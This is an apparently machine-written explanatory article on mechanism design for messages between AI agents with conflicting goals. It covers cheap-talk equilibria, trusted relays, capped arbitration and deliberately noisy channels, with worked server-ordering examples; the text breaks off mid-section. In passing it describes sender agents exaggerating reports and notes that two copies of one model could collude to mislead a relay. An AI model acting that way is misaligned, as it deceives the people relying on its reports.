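# Designing messages between AI agents: trusted relays, added noise and structured dialogue

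## Why agents with different goals withhold information

AI agents are programs that act on someone's behalf. They place orders, reserve capacity, negotiate prices and exchange messages with other agents. When two agents serve different people or firms (their principals), one often holds information that the other needs, and it may gain from reporting that information selectively. Economists have studied this situation among people since at least the early 1980s under the name of strategic communication, using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They also study how to design the rules of a conversation between parties with different goals. Adding a trusted go-between, making the channel unreliable on purpose, or requiring the parties to talk in stages can sometimes get more information across than a plain message would.

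Suppose a buyer's agent has to reserve between 0 and 1,000 servers from a cloud supplier for the coming month. The supplier's agent knows how many the job will need because it has logs from similar workloads. The buyer's agent has no such logs, so it asks. The supplier earns more from a larger order, but only up to a point, because a customer that pays for hundreds of idle servers is unlikely to come back. Say the supplier does best when the order exceeds the real need by 100 servers. Its agent then has an incentive to answer 500 when the job needs 400, so the buyer's agent has reason to doubt the answer.

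Agents can withhold information without anyone being malicious. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of recommender systems that optimize for engagement, sales assistants that optimize for purchases and negotiating agents that optimize for concessions. An agent's goal here means only the outcome that its reward or instructions rank highest. Two agents with different goals can even belong to the same owner. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) describes a company headquarters that sets the capacity of a new product line on the advice of a regional manager, who may gain from running a larger division. Two programs that one firm trained on different rewards would have the same kind of conflict.

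The problem goes away when the agents share both a reward and a code. With a shared reward, the agent that knows the facts gains nothing by hiding them. *Lecture 4* of a graduate game theory course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024) states formally that a fully honest solution exists under common interests. The agents also need a shared code because agents that learn separately may attach different meanings to the same message. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the general point about games with one common payoff: a central planner can pick one of several equally good joint plans, but independent learners can't work out from the shared payoff which of those plans the others will follow. An agreed protocol fixes that without any of the devices that follow.

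At the other extreme, one agent's gain is always the other's loss, and no message can help the receiver. The same holds if the supplier profits from every extra server without limit, because its agent would then send whichever message produced the largest order, regardless of need. *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* describes a similar supply-chain problem with the roles reversed. A manufacturer inflates its demand forecast so that its supplier will build plenty of capacity, and under standard theory the report is uninformative. Messages can be informative only if the sender also has a reason not to exaggerate. In *Strategic Communication for Capacity Alignment with Pricing in a Supply Chain*, the party that builds the capacity also sets the wholesale price, and a retailer can share its forecast truthfully as long as it does so before both decisions. In the server example, the supplier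 has a reason not to exaggerate because it wants to keep the customer.

### The standard model

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the model of these intermediate cases that most later work uses. The model allows many kinds of payoff, but people who want exact numbers nearly always choose the following version.

The state, θ, is the fact that matters, and it is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. In the example, it is the real need in thousands of servers. The sender (the supplier's agent) sees θ and sends one message. The receiver (the buyer's agent) reads the message and picks an action a, the size of the order. The receiver's loss is the squared error (a − θ)², so it wants a = θ. The sender's loss is (a − θ − b)², so it wants a = θ + b. The bias, b, is the distance between the actions the two agents want given the same facts, and in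 the example it is 0.1. Both agents know b and the distribution of θ, but only the sender knows θ itself.

The messages are cheap talk, meaning that sending them does not directly reduce the sender's payoff, they bind nobody, and the receiver cannot check them. The analysis depends on all three conditions. If the buyer's agent could audit the logs, for example, the supplier's agent could prove what it knew. Wolitzky notes that outcomes impossible under cheap talk would also become possible if the sender could commit in advance to a reporting policy, or if the receiver could commit to a rule for turning messages into orders.

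A solution of the model is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither agent gains by changing its own, given the other's.

### Why exact reports unravel

If the receiver believes every report, the sender won't report θ honestly. When it sees a need of 400 and wants an order of 500, it will report 500. If the receiver anticipates this and subtracts 100 from every report, the sender will add 200 instead. No fixed correction solves this, because as long as slightly different reports lead to slightly different orders, the sender can shift its report until it gets the order it wants.

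Exact reporting fails partly because the receiver acts sensibly on what it hears. If a buyer's agent could commit to ordering whatever number the supplier's agent named, it would order 100 servers too many, for a loss of at most b² = 0.01. This is better than anything plain cheap talk can achieve at this bias. Without that commitment, a buyer's agent that hears 500 and knows it means 400 does better to order 400. The supplier's agent can foresee this, so exact reporting breaks down.

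How honest a sender will be depends on how closely spaced the possible states are. Wolitzky gives an example with four states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. In state 0, the sender wants an action of 3/16. Telling the truth leads to an action of 0, which misses by 3/16, while claiming 1/4 misses by only 1/16, so the sender lies. If the bias were below 1/8, the nearest lie would miss by more than the truth does, and the sender would be honest. A finer grid brings the nearest lie closer, and on a continuous scale a small enough lie always exists. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) restates Crawford and Sobel's result that full transmission then requires zero bias.

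### Ranges in place of values

A coarser message can work in equilibrium even when an exact one cannot. Of any two orders that the receiver might place in equilibrium, the sender prefers whichever is closer to θ + b. There is therefore a dividing state below which the sender steers the receiver toward the lower order and above which it steers the receiver toward the higher one. Each order thus corresponds to one unbroken range of states, and the sender in effect reports only which range contains θ.

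The orders must also be at least 2b apart, so only a finite number fit on the scale. At the dividing state θ, the point θ + b is midway between the two orders. The low order is an average of states below θ, so it cannot be above θ. Each order is therefore at least b from the midpoint.

The same indifference fixes the widths. A receiver that knows only the range does best by ordering its midpoint. Let the range below the dividing line have width ℓ and the range above it width m. The low order then sits ℓ/2 below the line and the high order m/2 above it. The sender's favorite order, b above the line, has to be equally far from both:

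m/2 − b = ℓ/2 + b, so m = ℓ + 4b.

Each range is 4b longer than the one before, so reports of low need are fairly precise and reports of high need are vague. This makes sense because the sender is known to benefit from exaggerating, so its low reports are more credible.

With N messages, the widths must add up to 1, so the first range is 1/N − 2b(N − 1) long. This length must be positive, so N messages are possible only if the bias b is below 1/(2N(N − 1)). The limit is 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. By Hasani Balyani and colleagues' count, the sender can distinguish seven ranges at b = 0.01.

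The loss follows from the widths. Within a range of width ℓ the receiver's expected squared error is ℓ²/12, and an average over all the ranges gives, in Jain and Roy's form,

loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what N equal ranges would cost. The second is the price of their being unequal.

Crawford and Sobel proved that such interval equilibria exist for a much wider class of payoffs. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it, so the theorem still holds. Readers can check the formulas above directly, without relying on the disputed steps.

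### Two cases: b = 1/10 and b = 1/4

At b = 1/10 the agents can use at most two messages, because 1/10 exceeds the limit of 1/12 for three. The cut between the two falls at 1/2 − 2/10 = 0.3, or 300 servers. The supplier's agent reports "low" for a need below 300 and "high" for a need above it, and the buyer's agent orders 150 or 650 servers accordingly. At a need of exactly 300 the supplier wants 400, which is 250 away from either order. The receiver's loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 = 37/1200, or 0.0308. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) uses the same case as its benchmark.

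The agents cannot agree on an even split at 500, although it would be more informative. Under that split, the buyer's agent would order 250 on "low" and 750 on "high". A supplier's agent that sees a need of 450 wants 550, which is closer to 750 than to 250, so it reports "high". So does every supplier's agent that sees a need above 400. Once the buyer's agent works this out, it changes its orders to 200 and 700, which lowers the dividing line to 350. The line drops to 325 in the next round and eventually settles at 300.

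If the supplier instead wants 250 servers too many (b = 1/4), the dividing line starts from the same even split and falls to 250, then 125, then 62.5, halving each time toward zero. The formula also gives the first of two ranges a width of 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. No informative equilibrium exists, so the buyer's agent orders 500 whatever it hears, and its loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. Game theorists call this babbling, an equilibrium in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. The typical (root-mean-square) error is about 289 servers under babbling, compared with about 176 with two messages at the lower bias.

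### The sender loses too

One might expect the sender to profit from all this vagueness. On average it does not. Expand its expected loss:

E(a − θ − b)² = E(a − θ)² − 2b·E(a − θ) + b².

A receiver that draws correct inferences orders the average state given what it has heard, so its errors average to zero and the middle term disappears. The sender's expected loss is therefore the receiver's plus b². In equilibrium, the sender can't raise the average order. It can only affect how widely orders scatter around the truth, and more scatter raises both agents' expected losses equally.

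| | b = 1/10 | b = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the best equilibrium | 2, cut at 0.3 | 1 (babbling) |
| Receiver's actions | 0.15 and 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Receiver's loss | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |
| Sender's loss | 0.0408 | 0.1458 |
| Sender's loss if the receiver knew θ | 0.0100 | 0.0625 |

The last row shows how much worse off the sender is because it isn't credible. At b = 1/10, the sender's loss would fall by about three quarters if the receiver knew the facts. Both principals can therefore have a reason to adopt a better communication system, even though their agents disagree about every order.

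*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) stresses that the shared interest holds before the sender learns the state but can fail afterwards. For example, a supplier's agent that already knows the need is 400 wants an order of 500. Babbling delivers exactly that, whereas the two-message equilibrium delivers 650. The principals would therefore have to agree on the system before the logs come in.

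### Babbling is always possible

Babbling is an equilibrium at every bias, including zero, and at b = 1/4 it is the only one. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender has no reason to put information into them, and the receiver is then right to ignore them. The one-line proof in *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) is that the receiver can always act on its prior odds, whatever the sender transmits. If there is an equilibrium with seven different messages, there are also equilibria with six, five and so on down to one.

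Researchers usually assume the most informative equilibrium, and they have decent reasons. Both agents prefer it on average. It also passes a test that Wolitzky describes, which an equilibrium passes if a sender in the lowest state would not want to prove its state even if it could. When b = 1/10, a supplier's agent that sees a need of zero wants an order of 100, but under babbling it gets 500. Proving its state would bring an order of 0, which is only 100 off target, so it would want to do so. In the two-message equilibrium it gets 150, which is only 50 off target, so it would not. Still, Jain and Roy, who adopt this selection, concede that babbling cannot be ruled out and that their results fail if the agents babble. The test shows which equilibrium looks reasonable to someone studying the game, but it doesn't explain how two programs that begin by ignoring each other would arrive at a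 common code.

People can also cooperate more than the theory predicts. In the laboratory experiments of *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing*, the parties cooperated even though the only equilibrium was uninformative, and they did so without reputations to protect or complex contracts. A theorem about the best equilibrium gives the most that calculating agents could achieve under a given set of rules, and a real pair may do better or worse.

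### Three devices and their shared premises

A designer who cannot change the agents' goals can still change the rules for how they communicate. A trusted relay (called a mediator in game theory) receives the sender's report in private and gives the receiver a recommendation, using a rule the designer fixed in advance. The receiver can ignore the recommendation. Added noise randomly replaces or drops messages at a rate that the designer sets and both agents know. Structured dialogue is a fixed protocol in which the two agents exchange messages directly over several rounds. For some values of b, each of these methods can do better than the best plain message.

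The theorems behind all three rest on the same premises:

- Both agents know the bias b. The designer needs it too, because the right recommendations, noise rate or protocol depend on it.
- The sender calculates. It sends whichever message serves its goal best, and neither habit nor a taste for honesty moves it. The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested mostly did not behave this way.
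- The receiver draws correct inferences. It knows what each message means given the sender's strategy and the rules, and it acts on the resulting average. Without this the b² identity fails, and with it the argument that both sides gain.
- The rule holds. The relay, the noise rate or the protocol works as announced, and both agents believe that it does. A sender that suspects the relay of forwarding its exact report will treat the relay as it would treat the receiver.
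- The agents have no other channel. A sender that can repeat a lost message until it arrives has removed the noise, and one that can write to the receiver directly may undo what the relay held back.

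## What a trusted relay can and cannot add

In plain talk, without a relay, the supplier's agent knows exactly which order each of its messages will produce, which is a large part of why the buyer's agent can't rely on it. A trusted relay can remove that certainty. After the sender reports privately to the relay, the relay draws a recommended action from a probability distribution p(a | θ) that depends only on the report. The receiver sees the recommendation but not the report. The designer publishes this rule before the sender learns the state, and nobody can change it afterwards.

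Since the sender can lie and the receiver can ignore the recommendation, the rule must satisfy two conditions:

- The truth-telling constraint requires that, in every state θ, an honest report gives the sender an expected loss E(a − θ − b)² no larger than any other report would.
- The obedience constraint requires that, whenever the relay recommends a, the average state given that recommendation is a itself. A receiver with squared-error loss then can't improve on a.

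A more complex protocol, with coded reports or several rounds of queries, cannot beat the best relay of this simple kind. This follows from the revelation principle, which Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges developed for games of this kind in the 1980s. For any equilibrium of any protocol, a new relay can ask the sender for the state, carry out the sender's part of the old protocol on its behalf, and recommend the action that the receiver would have chosen at the end. A sender that gained by lying to the new relay would also have gained by abandoning its old strategy, and the same goes for a receiver that disobeyed. As Goltsman and colleagues point out, direct dialogue between the agents can therefore never beat the best relay.

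### Why a useful relay has to randomize

Forwarders and censors resemble relays but do less. A forwarder passes the report on unchanged, while a censor coarsens reports by withholding them or rounding them into categories under a fixed rule. With one informed sender, neither adds anything because the sender could have done the same thing itself, as Goltsman and colleagues point out.

Suppose a censor replaces every reported need below 300 servers with "low" and every other report with "high". The supplier's agent knows this, so when it picks a number it is choosing one of the two words, as if it were writing to the buyer's agent directly. The buyer's agent draws the same inference from the word and places the same order. Any outcome the censor can support is therefore already an equilibrium of direct communication. The same argument applies to every rule that gives one fixed recommendation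 for each report, so only rules with some randomness could make new outcomes possible.

The sender can't add that randomness itself. In equilibrium, an agent randomizes only between messages that serve it equally well, so a supplier's agent that gains from saying "high" would never say "low" one time in ten. A relay can add the randomness because it has no stake in the order.

### A rule for b = 1/4

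When the supplier wants an order 250 servers larger than needed, plain talk conveys no information, but the following relay does better. If the reported need is below 167 servers (1/6 on the unit scale), it recommends an order of 250. If the reported need is higher, it recommends 583 (7/12) with probability 0.9 and 250 with probability 0.1.

The truth-telling constraint holds because the supplier's agent can choose only between a low report and a high one. One high report in ten still produces the low order of 250, but the agent can't influence that, so it compares 250 with the high order of 583. At a need of 100 it wants 350, which is 100 away from the low order and 233 away from the high one, so it reports honestly. At a need of 200 it wants 450 and prefers 583. Its preference switches at a need of 167, where it wants 417, halfway between the two orders.

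The buyer's agent has no reason to disobey the relay, because each recommendation equals the average need among the cases where the relay sends it. A recommendation of 583 means that the need is between 167 and 1,000, a range that averages 583. When the recommendation is 250, the need is below 167 in two thirds of cases and averages 83. In the other third, the relay has replaced a high recommendation, and the need averages 583. The overall average is 2/3 × 83 + 1/3 × 583 = 250.

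Without the replacements, "low" would mean an average need of 83 servers, and the buyer's agent would order 83. A supplier's agent that sees a need of 100 and wants an order of 350 would then exaggerate, because 350 is closer to 583, the order it would get by reporting "high". With an occasional false "low", the buyer's agent orders more than 83 when it receives that report, which makes a low report acceptable to a supplier whose customer needs few servers.

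The receiver's loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0625, and the sender's from 0.1458 to 0.1250. The typical error falls from 289 servers to 250. Some months are still much worse than this average, since a buyer that needs 1,000 servers has a one in ten chance of getting 250. A channel that loses messages at the right rate produces the same outcome without a third program.

### The most that any relay can gain

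Goltsman and colleagues prove that no relay can reduce the receiver's loss below b(1 − b)/3, and that some relay achieves this bound for every bias b up to 1/2. For larger biases, communication is useless even with a relay. Their proof combines the two constraints. Let L₀ be the sender's expected loss in the lowest state, θ = 0, R the receiver's loss, and v the variance of the recommended action.

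Truth-telling fixes how the sender's loss changes from one state to the next. Since an honest report is already the best one, a small rise in θ changes the loss only through the sender's own target, at the rate −2(ȳ(θ) − θ − b), where ȳ(θ) is the average recommendation after report θ. The average loss over all states is then

L₀ − 2∫(1 − θ)(ȳ(θ) − θ − b) dθ.

Obedience makes the recommendations average 1/2 and makes their covariance with the state equal to v. With these values, the expression becomes L₀ + b − 1/6 + 2v. Obedience also implies that R = 1/12 − v and, by the identity from the standard model, that the sender's average loss is R + b². Putting the pieces together gives

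R = (b(1 − b) + L₀)/3.

A loss can't be negative, so the best possible rule has L₀ = 0, which means a sender in the lowest state gets exactly the action it wants. The rule above does this, since a supplier's agent that sees a need of zero wants 250 servers and gets 250.

The formula also applies to plain talk, so the best relay lowers the receiver's loss by exactly a third of the value of L₀ without a relay. Under babbling at b = 1/4, a supplier's agent that sees a need of zero wants 250 and gets 500. L₀ is 0.0625, so the best relay lowers the receiver's loss by 0.0208. At b = 1/10, the same agent wants 100 and gets 150 in the two-message equilibrium. L₀ is only 0.0025, so the best relay lowers the receiver's loss from 0.0308 to 0.0300, or by less than 3 percent.

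The rule that achieves this is also more complicated. It recommends 100 servers for needs below 40, 180 for needs between 40 and 320, and 660 for anything higher, and it replaces one recommendation in 126 (about 0.8 percent) with a recommendation of 100 servers. A designer would have to set that replacement rate for a gain that few buyers would notice.

Jain and Roy observe that, for each number of messages, plain talk does as well as the best relay at one bias and worse at the others. Setting L₀ to zero in the interval equilibria puts these biases at b = 1/(2N²) for N messages, which is 1/8 for two messages and 1/18 for three. The relay's advantage in this model is largest at b = 1/4, the bias used in the worked example.

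### Binding the receiver

The obedience constraint makes the receiver much worse off. If the receiver instead has to carry out whatever the rule prescribes, the third party becomes an arbitrator. Goltsman and colleagues show that, for b up to 1/2, the best arbitrator lets the sender choose any action up to a cap of 1 − b. With b = 1/10, the supplier's agent can order up to 900 servers. It orders 100 too many when the need is below 800, and 900 when the need is above that.

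Over the uncapped range the receiver loses b², and the total comes to b² − 4b³/3.

| | b = 1/10 | b = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver's loss, plain talk | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |
| Receiver's loss, best relay | 0.0300 | 0.0625 |
| Receiver's loss, capped discretion | 0.0087 | 0.0417 |
| Sender's loss, plain talk | 0.0408 | 0.1458 |
| Sender's loss, best relay | 0.0400 | 0.1250 |
| Sender's loss, capped discretion | 0.0027 | 0.0417 |

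Both agents do much better than with a relay, especially at the lower bias. Even with no cap, the buyer's loss is b², which equals its loss with the best relay at b = 1/4 and is lower at every smaller bias.

Adding randomness to a binding rule does not help the receiver here. To bring low orders closer to the need, the rule would have to make larger orders riskier, because otherwise the supplier's agent would claim a larger need. Goltsman and colleagues calculate that the added risk hurts the receiver more than the correction helps.

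A builder can impose capped discretion only if it controls the final order. That is realistic when one firm owns both agents, when the ordering software takes the supplier's figure directly, or when a contract commits the buyer to accept it. Jain and Roy give a public-sector example, a fiscal rule that caps a spending agency's budget. The commitment has to be binding because every order below the cap reveals the true need, which tempts the buyer to cut the order. If the buyer's agent can still do so, the two agents are back to plain talk.

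### When several agents know the facts

A relay can do more when two agents hold the same information, because it can compare their reports. *Mediated Cheap Talk Design (with proofs)* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2022) studies a receiver with two possible actions and two senders that both see the state. In its first example, half of all products are good, and a customer will buy one only if it is good with probability at least 3/4. A seller that profits from every sale would always call the product good, so the customer never buys.

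Now suppose the product is a car, and a technician who has tested it also profits from every sale. The relay asks the seller and the technician in private and recommends buying only if both report a good car. If the car is bad and one of them says so, the other can't bring about a sale by lying. Honest reports therefore form an equilibrium, and the customer learns the quality exactly. This rule involves no randomness, and the customer could apply it without the relay if both messages arrived simultaneously. The order of speaking matters, however. Arieli and colleagues cite an earlier result by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan that, in a model like Crawford and Sobel's where two senders speak in turn, the receiver never benefits from consulting the second if both are biased in the same direction.

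The relay can also serve the senders. It could recommend every good car and one bad car in three, so that a recommended car has exactly the 3/4 chance of being good that the customer requires. Both senders still report honestly, because a disagreement would mean no sale.

For the general case, let p(ω) be the probability that the relay recommends action 0 in state ω. Arieli and colleagues prove that a rule can elicit honest reports exactly when p(ω) ≥ p(ω′) for every pair of states such that one sender strictly prefers action 0 in ω and the other strictly prefers action 1 in ω′. This condition doesn't depend on the prior odds of the states, though the receiver's obedience does. So the relay must recommend action 0 with the same probability in all states where the senders disagree in the same way. If the seller wants a sale and a rival dealer wants none, whatever the car's quality, then p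 must be the same for good cars and bad ones, and the relay's advice is worthless.

These results protect only against one sender lying alone. In the car example, the seller and the technician would both gain by calling every car good, as long as the customer kept following the relay. If they can talk to each other, they could agree to do this, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't rule it out. Two copies of one model working for the same supplier would therefore be poor checks on each other.

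### Other games, other answers

When the supplier earns a constant profit on every extra server, plain talk fails and a relay can't help. The supplier's agent will pick whichever report leads to the highest average order, so it reports honestly only if that average is the same in every state. The recommendation then has zero covariance with the state. If the buyer's agent is willing to follow the recommendation, this covariance equals the recommendation's variance, so the variance is also zero and the relay recommends 500 every time.

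A relay can help somewhat when payoffs are less regular. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2023) studies senders whose payoff depends only on what the receiver does, not on the state. In plain talk, every message such a sender uses must give it the same payoff. With a relay, only the average payoff after each report must be the same, so payoffs can differ between individual recommendations. This weaker requirement can raise the sender's payoff. But Corrao and Dai show that whenever plain talk gives the sender less than an advance commitment to a reporting policy would, a relay does too.

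Verifiable evidence changes the result further. In *Mediated Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026), the sender can send some messages only in certain states, as when a supplier's agent can attach real usage logs. If the sender's preferences don't depend on the state and each state has a message available only in that state, a relay can produce every outcome that satisfies obedience. The relay checks the evidence, reveals only what the designer wants the receiver to learn about the state, and punishes any other message with the action the sender likes least. For some receiver payoffs, a single message that rules out one state is enough for the relay to raise the sender's payoff. If the receiver has only two actions and no message rules out a state, the sender does no better with a relay than with direct communication.

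In these evidence results, the sender benefits, sometimes at the receiver's expense. In one of Whitmeyer and Zhang's constructions, the receiver follows a recommendation that it would have rejected if it had seen the underlying message. A buyer whose supplier can prove its figures should probably ask for the proof directly.

Agents often act on their own information as well as report it. An agent that sets prices for a shop could misreport its costs to a relay and then ignore the price that the relay recommends. Game theorists call this a double deviation. The relay's rule must deter this combination too, so the two constraints from the sender–receiver model no longer suffice. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) works out when a relay can still be informative for competing firms that set prices, and finds that it never can if the private information concerns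 costs. A firm with high costs wants to charge a high price, but it gains relatively little when its rivals charge high prices, because its margin is thin. To keep reports honest, the relay would have to steer rivals toward high prices when a firm reports low costs, but it would have to do the opposite to get firms to follow its recommendations.

When the private information concerns demand, these two requirements align, and a relay can work if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. In Dai and Merotto's rule, each firm reports whether its demand is above or below a cutoff. When all of them report low demand, the relay sometimes reveals this to everyone. A firm that reports low demand loses some of the benefit of its rivals' high prices but gets better information. Whenever such a rule works, some version of it makes every firm better off, whatever its demand. Public messages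 among the same firms would be uninformative as long as prices exceed costs. Customers may not benefit, and Dai and Merotto note that regulators already worry about pricing software that pools competitors' data.

### Finding the rule

For a finite list of states and actions, a designer can compute the best relay with standard software. The unknowns are the probabilities p(a | θ), and the objective and the truth-telling and obedience constraints are all linear in them, so the task is a linear program. With 20 states and 20 actions, the program has 400 unknowns, 380 truth-telling inequalities and 380 obedience inequalities, and an ordinary laptop can solve it almost at once. Goltsman and colleagues mention a spreadsheet by Myerson that computes such rules for discrete versions of the standard model. For two senders with the same preferences and a receiver with two actions, Arieli and colleagues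 give a faster method. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of states.

Plain talk is much harder to optimize. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is NP-hard to find an equilibrium within a certain constant of the best one, whether "best" means the highest payoff for the sender or the highest total welfare. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Even deciding whether the receiver can do better than under babbling is NP-hard.

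These are worst-case results about arbitrary payoffs. They don't apply to the standard model because of its interval structure, and Babichenko and colleagues give efficient methods for a fixed number of states and for a receiver with two actions. A builder with an irregular payoff table may still be able to calculate a good relay, and exactly how each agent should behave, but not what the agents could have achieved without it. The builder would then have no baseline for judging whether the relay was worth adding.

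### An optimal relay with human subjects

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested a relay of this kind in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*. Pairs of subjects had to divide 100 points. Each subject was either strong or weak, and only that subject knew which. If a pair failed to agree, the total shrank to 70. A strong subject then took all 70 from a weak one, while two subjects of equal strength got 35 each. In one setup, the subjects sent each other messages about their strength before making demands. In the other, they reported their strength to a computer, which followed the theoretically optimal rule and recommended a split that either subject could reject.

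Casella and colleagues ran 12 sessions of 12 subjects, mostly students at Columbia and Barnard, with 20 rounds under each arrangement. In half the sessions, half the subjects were strong. The computer then proposed an even split if both players reported being weak. If one reported strong and the other weak, it proposed 70–30 with probability 5/8 and an even split otherwise. If both reported strong, it proposed an even split half the time and otherwise refused to mediate, which led to conflict. The threat of refusal was meant to discourage weak players from posing as strong. A screen in the room showed the rule throughout. In the other sessions, only a third of the subjects were strong, and the computer used a different rule.

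The relay made people more honest. With half the subjects strong, 57 percent of weak players admitted their weakness when using the computer relay, compared with 31 percent in direct talk. With a third strong, the figures were 64 and 30 percent. But settlement rates didn't differ detectably from those in direct talk, and they were well below the theoretical rates of 87.5 percent under the first rule and 77.8 percent under the second. When another subject played the relay without a fixed rule, pairs settled about 8 percentage points less often than in direct talk.

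Casella and colleagues trace part of the failure to the hidden information that the optimal rule depends on. Take a strong player who is offered 50 points when half the subjects are strong. If everyone reports honestly, the opponent is strong with probability 4/7 and weak with probability 3/7. Fighting is then worth 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50, the same as accepting. If even a few weak players pose as strong, the opponent is more likely to be weak, so fighting is worth more than 50 and the strong player should reject the offer. A small amount of dishonesty can therefore cause a large increase in conflict. The game also has several worse equilibria, and subjects had only a weak incentive to correct most of their mistakes because they lost few points by making them.

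The two-recommendation rule for servers is more robust in this respect, because a buyer's agent that suspects some misreporting changes its order only a little, whereas the strong player in the experiment switches from accepting to fighting. Suppose that at b = 1/4 the agents start from an even split at 500 and keep adjusting to each other, while the relay keeps turning one "high" in ten into "low". The dividing line moves to 273, then 189, then 170, and settles at 167. Without the relay, it fell to zero. Babbling is still an equilibrium with the relay, however.

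*Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2019) provides the closest laboratory evidence for this kind of game, testing a relay between one informed sender and one receiver. The experiment used payoffs for which direct talk could convey nothing in equilibrium, and a relay rule that scrambled messages enough to make honesty worthwhile, though it wasn't the best possible rule. With the relay, subjects moved toward sending different messages in different states, and their payoffs were moderately higher than with direct talk. Senders still revealed less than the theory predicted, and this shortfall persisted throughout the experiment.

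## Making a channel deliberately unreliable

Changing one "high" report in ten to "low" is the only thing the relay in the server example does that plain talk cannot. This takes no judgment or knowledge of the need, so an unreliable channel could do it just as well. Engineers usually try to remove such faults, but the right fault rate can get more information across between agents with different goals.

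### A pigeon that gets lost half the time

Roger Myerson illustrated the idea with a carrier pigeon. The sender knows whether the state is A or B, which are equally likely, and the receiver chooses between actions X, Y and Z. *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) lists these payoffs (the sender's comes first):

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
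| State B | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

A receiver that knows nothing chooses Y for a payoff of 2, because X and Z would each earn it 1.5 on average.

A pigeon that always arrives when released doesn't help. If the sender released it only in state A, the receiver would choose X when the pigeon came and Z when it didn't. But in state B the sender gets 0 from Z and 1 from X, so it would release the pigeon in state B as well. The pigeon would then come in both states, so the receiver would learn nothing from it and go back to Y.

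The result changes if half of all pigeons get lost and the receiver can't tell a lost pigeon from one that never left. The sender again releases the pigeon only in state A. If it arrives, the receiver knows the state is A and chooses X. If it doesn't, the state is B with probability 2/3 and A with probability 1/3. Y and Z are then both worth 2 to the receiver, so it may as well choose Y.

The sender has no reason to deviate. In state B, keeping the pigeon at home leads to Y and a payoff of 2, while releasing it would lead to X half the time and lower the average payoff to 1.5. In state A, releasing it yields an average of 1, compared with 0 for keeping it. The sender's average payoff over both states rises from 1 to 1.5, and the receiver's rises from 2 to 2.25. The receiver can no longer infer state B from silence, so a sender in state B doesn't need to imitate state A.

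This example has no safety margin, because the receiver is exactly indifferent after silence. If only 49 percent of pigeons got lost, silence would be slightly stronger evidence for B, and the receiver would choose Z. The sender would then release the pigeon in both states, and the scheme would fail. A careful designer would therefore set the loss rate slightly above 50 percent.

In their laboratory test of mediated talk, Blume and colleagues used a scheme much like the pigeon and deliberately left such a margin. With their payoffs, a loss rate of 30 percent would have been just enough, but they set it at 50 percent. In theory, the margin would lower the receiver's earnings only slightly, from 102 points at the best loss rate to 100, still above the 95 points available without communication. But the actual receivers averaged less than 95 because they read too much into the messages. They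 would have done better to ignore the messages and take the safe action every time. The gain from noise therefore depends heavily on the receiver drawing correct inferences.

### Random replacement in the standard model

In *Noisy talk*, Blume and colleagues added noise to the standard model. In the server example, their rules work like this:

1. The supplier's agent sees the need and sends any number between 0 and 1.
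2. With probability 1 − ε, the number arrives unchanged. With probability ε, the channel replaces it with a number drawn at random from the whole scale, whatever the agent sent.
3. The buyer's agent sees one number, cannot tell whether it is the original, and orders the average need given that number.

The numbers are only labels, and their meaning depends on how the supplier's agent uses them.

The supplier's agent can't influence what happens when the channel replaces its number, so it chooses as if the number will arrive. Each order therefore still corresponds to one unbroken range of needs, as in plain talk. The buyer's agent knows it may be reading a random number, so it moves its order toward the overall average of 500. This raises the order after a low report, which makes a supplier that wants large orders more willing to report a low need. It also lowers the order after a high report,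 which takes the order further from what the supplier wants.

### Why the code matters

The agents can keep the helpful effect and avoid the harmful one by reserving a single number, say 1, for every need above the dividing line. For needs below the line, the supplier's agent picks at random from all the other numbers. A random replacement has zero probability of being exactly 1, so a buyer's agent that receives 1 knows it is genuine, and only the low reports are in doubt. Blume and colleagues call this front-loading.

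At b = 1/4, where plain talk conveys nothing, the best replacement rate is 10 percent and the dividing line is at 167 servers. A buyer's agent that receives 1 orders 583, the average of the upper range. It receives some other number in 25 percent of months. In 15 percent, that number is a genuine low report and the need averages 83. In the other 10 percent, it is a replacement, which carries no information, so the need averages 500. The buyer's agent therefore orders

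(0.15 × 83 + 0.10 × 500)/0.25 = 250.

The optimal relay gives the same two orders with the same probabilities, so the receiver's loss is again 0.0625. Replacing a low report changes nothing, because the replacement looks like any other low report.

With the same 10 percent noise and a different code, the agents do worse:

| Labels for low needs (b = 1/4, ε = 0.1) | Dividing line | Receiver's loss |
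|---|---|---|
| All but one | 167 servers | 0.0625 |
| Half of them | 128 servers | 0.0650 |
| Only one | None (babbling) | 0.0833 |

When each range gets half the labels, some replacements are high reports, so the buyer's agent has to discount those too, but most of the gain remains. When low needs have only one label, a low report is unmistakable, so the buyer's agent has no reason to add to its order. A supplier's agent with a low need then exaggerates, just as it would over a perfect channel.

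For biases between 1/8 and 1/2, Blume and colleagues' formula for the best replacement rate simplifies to

ε = (8b − 1)/(8(1 + b)).

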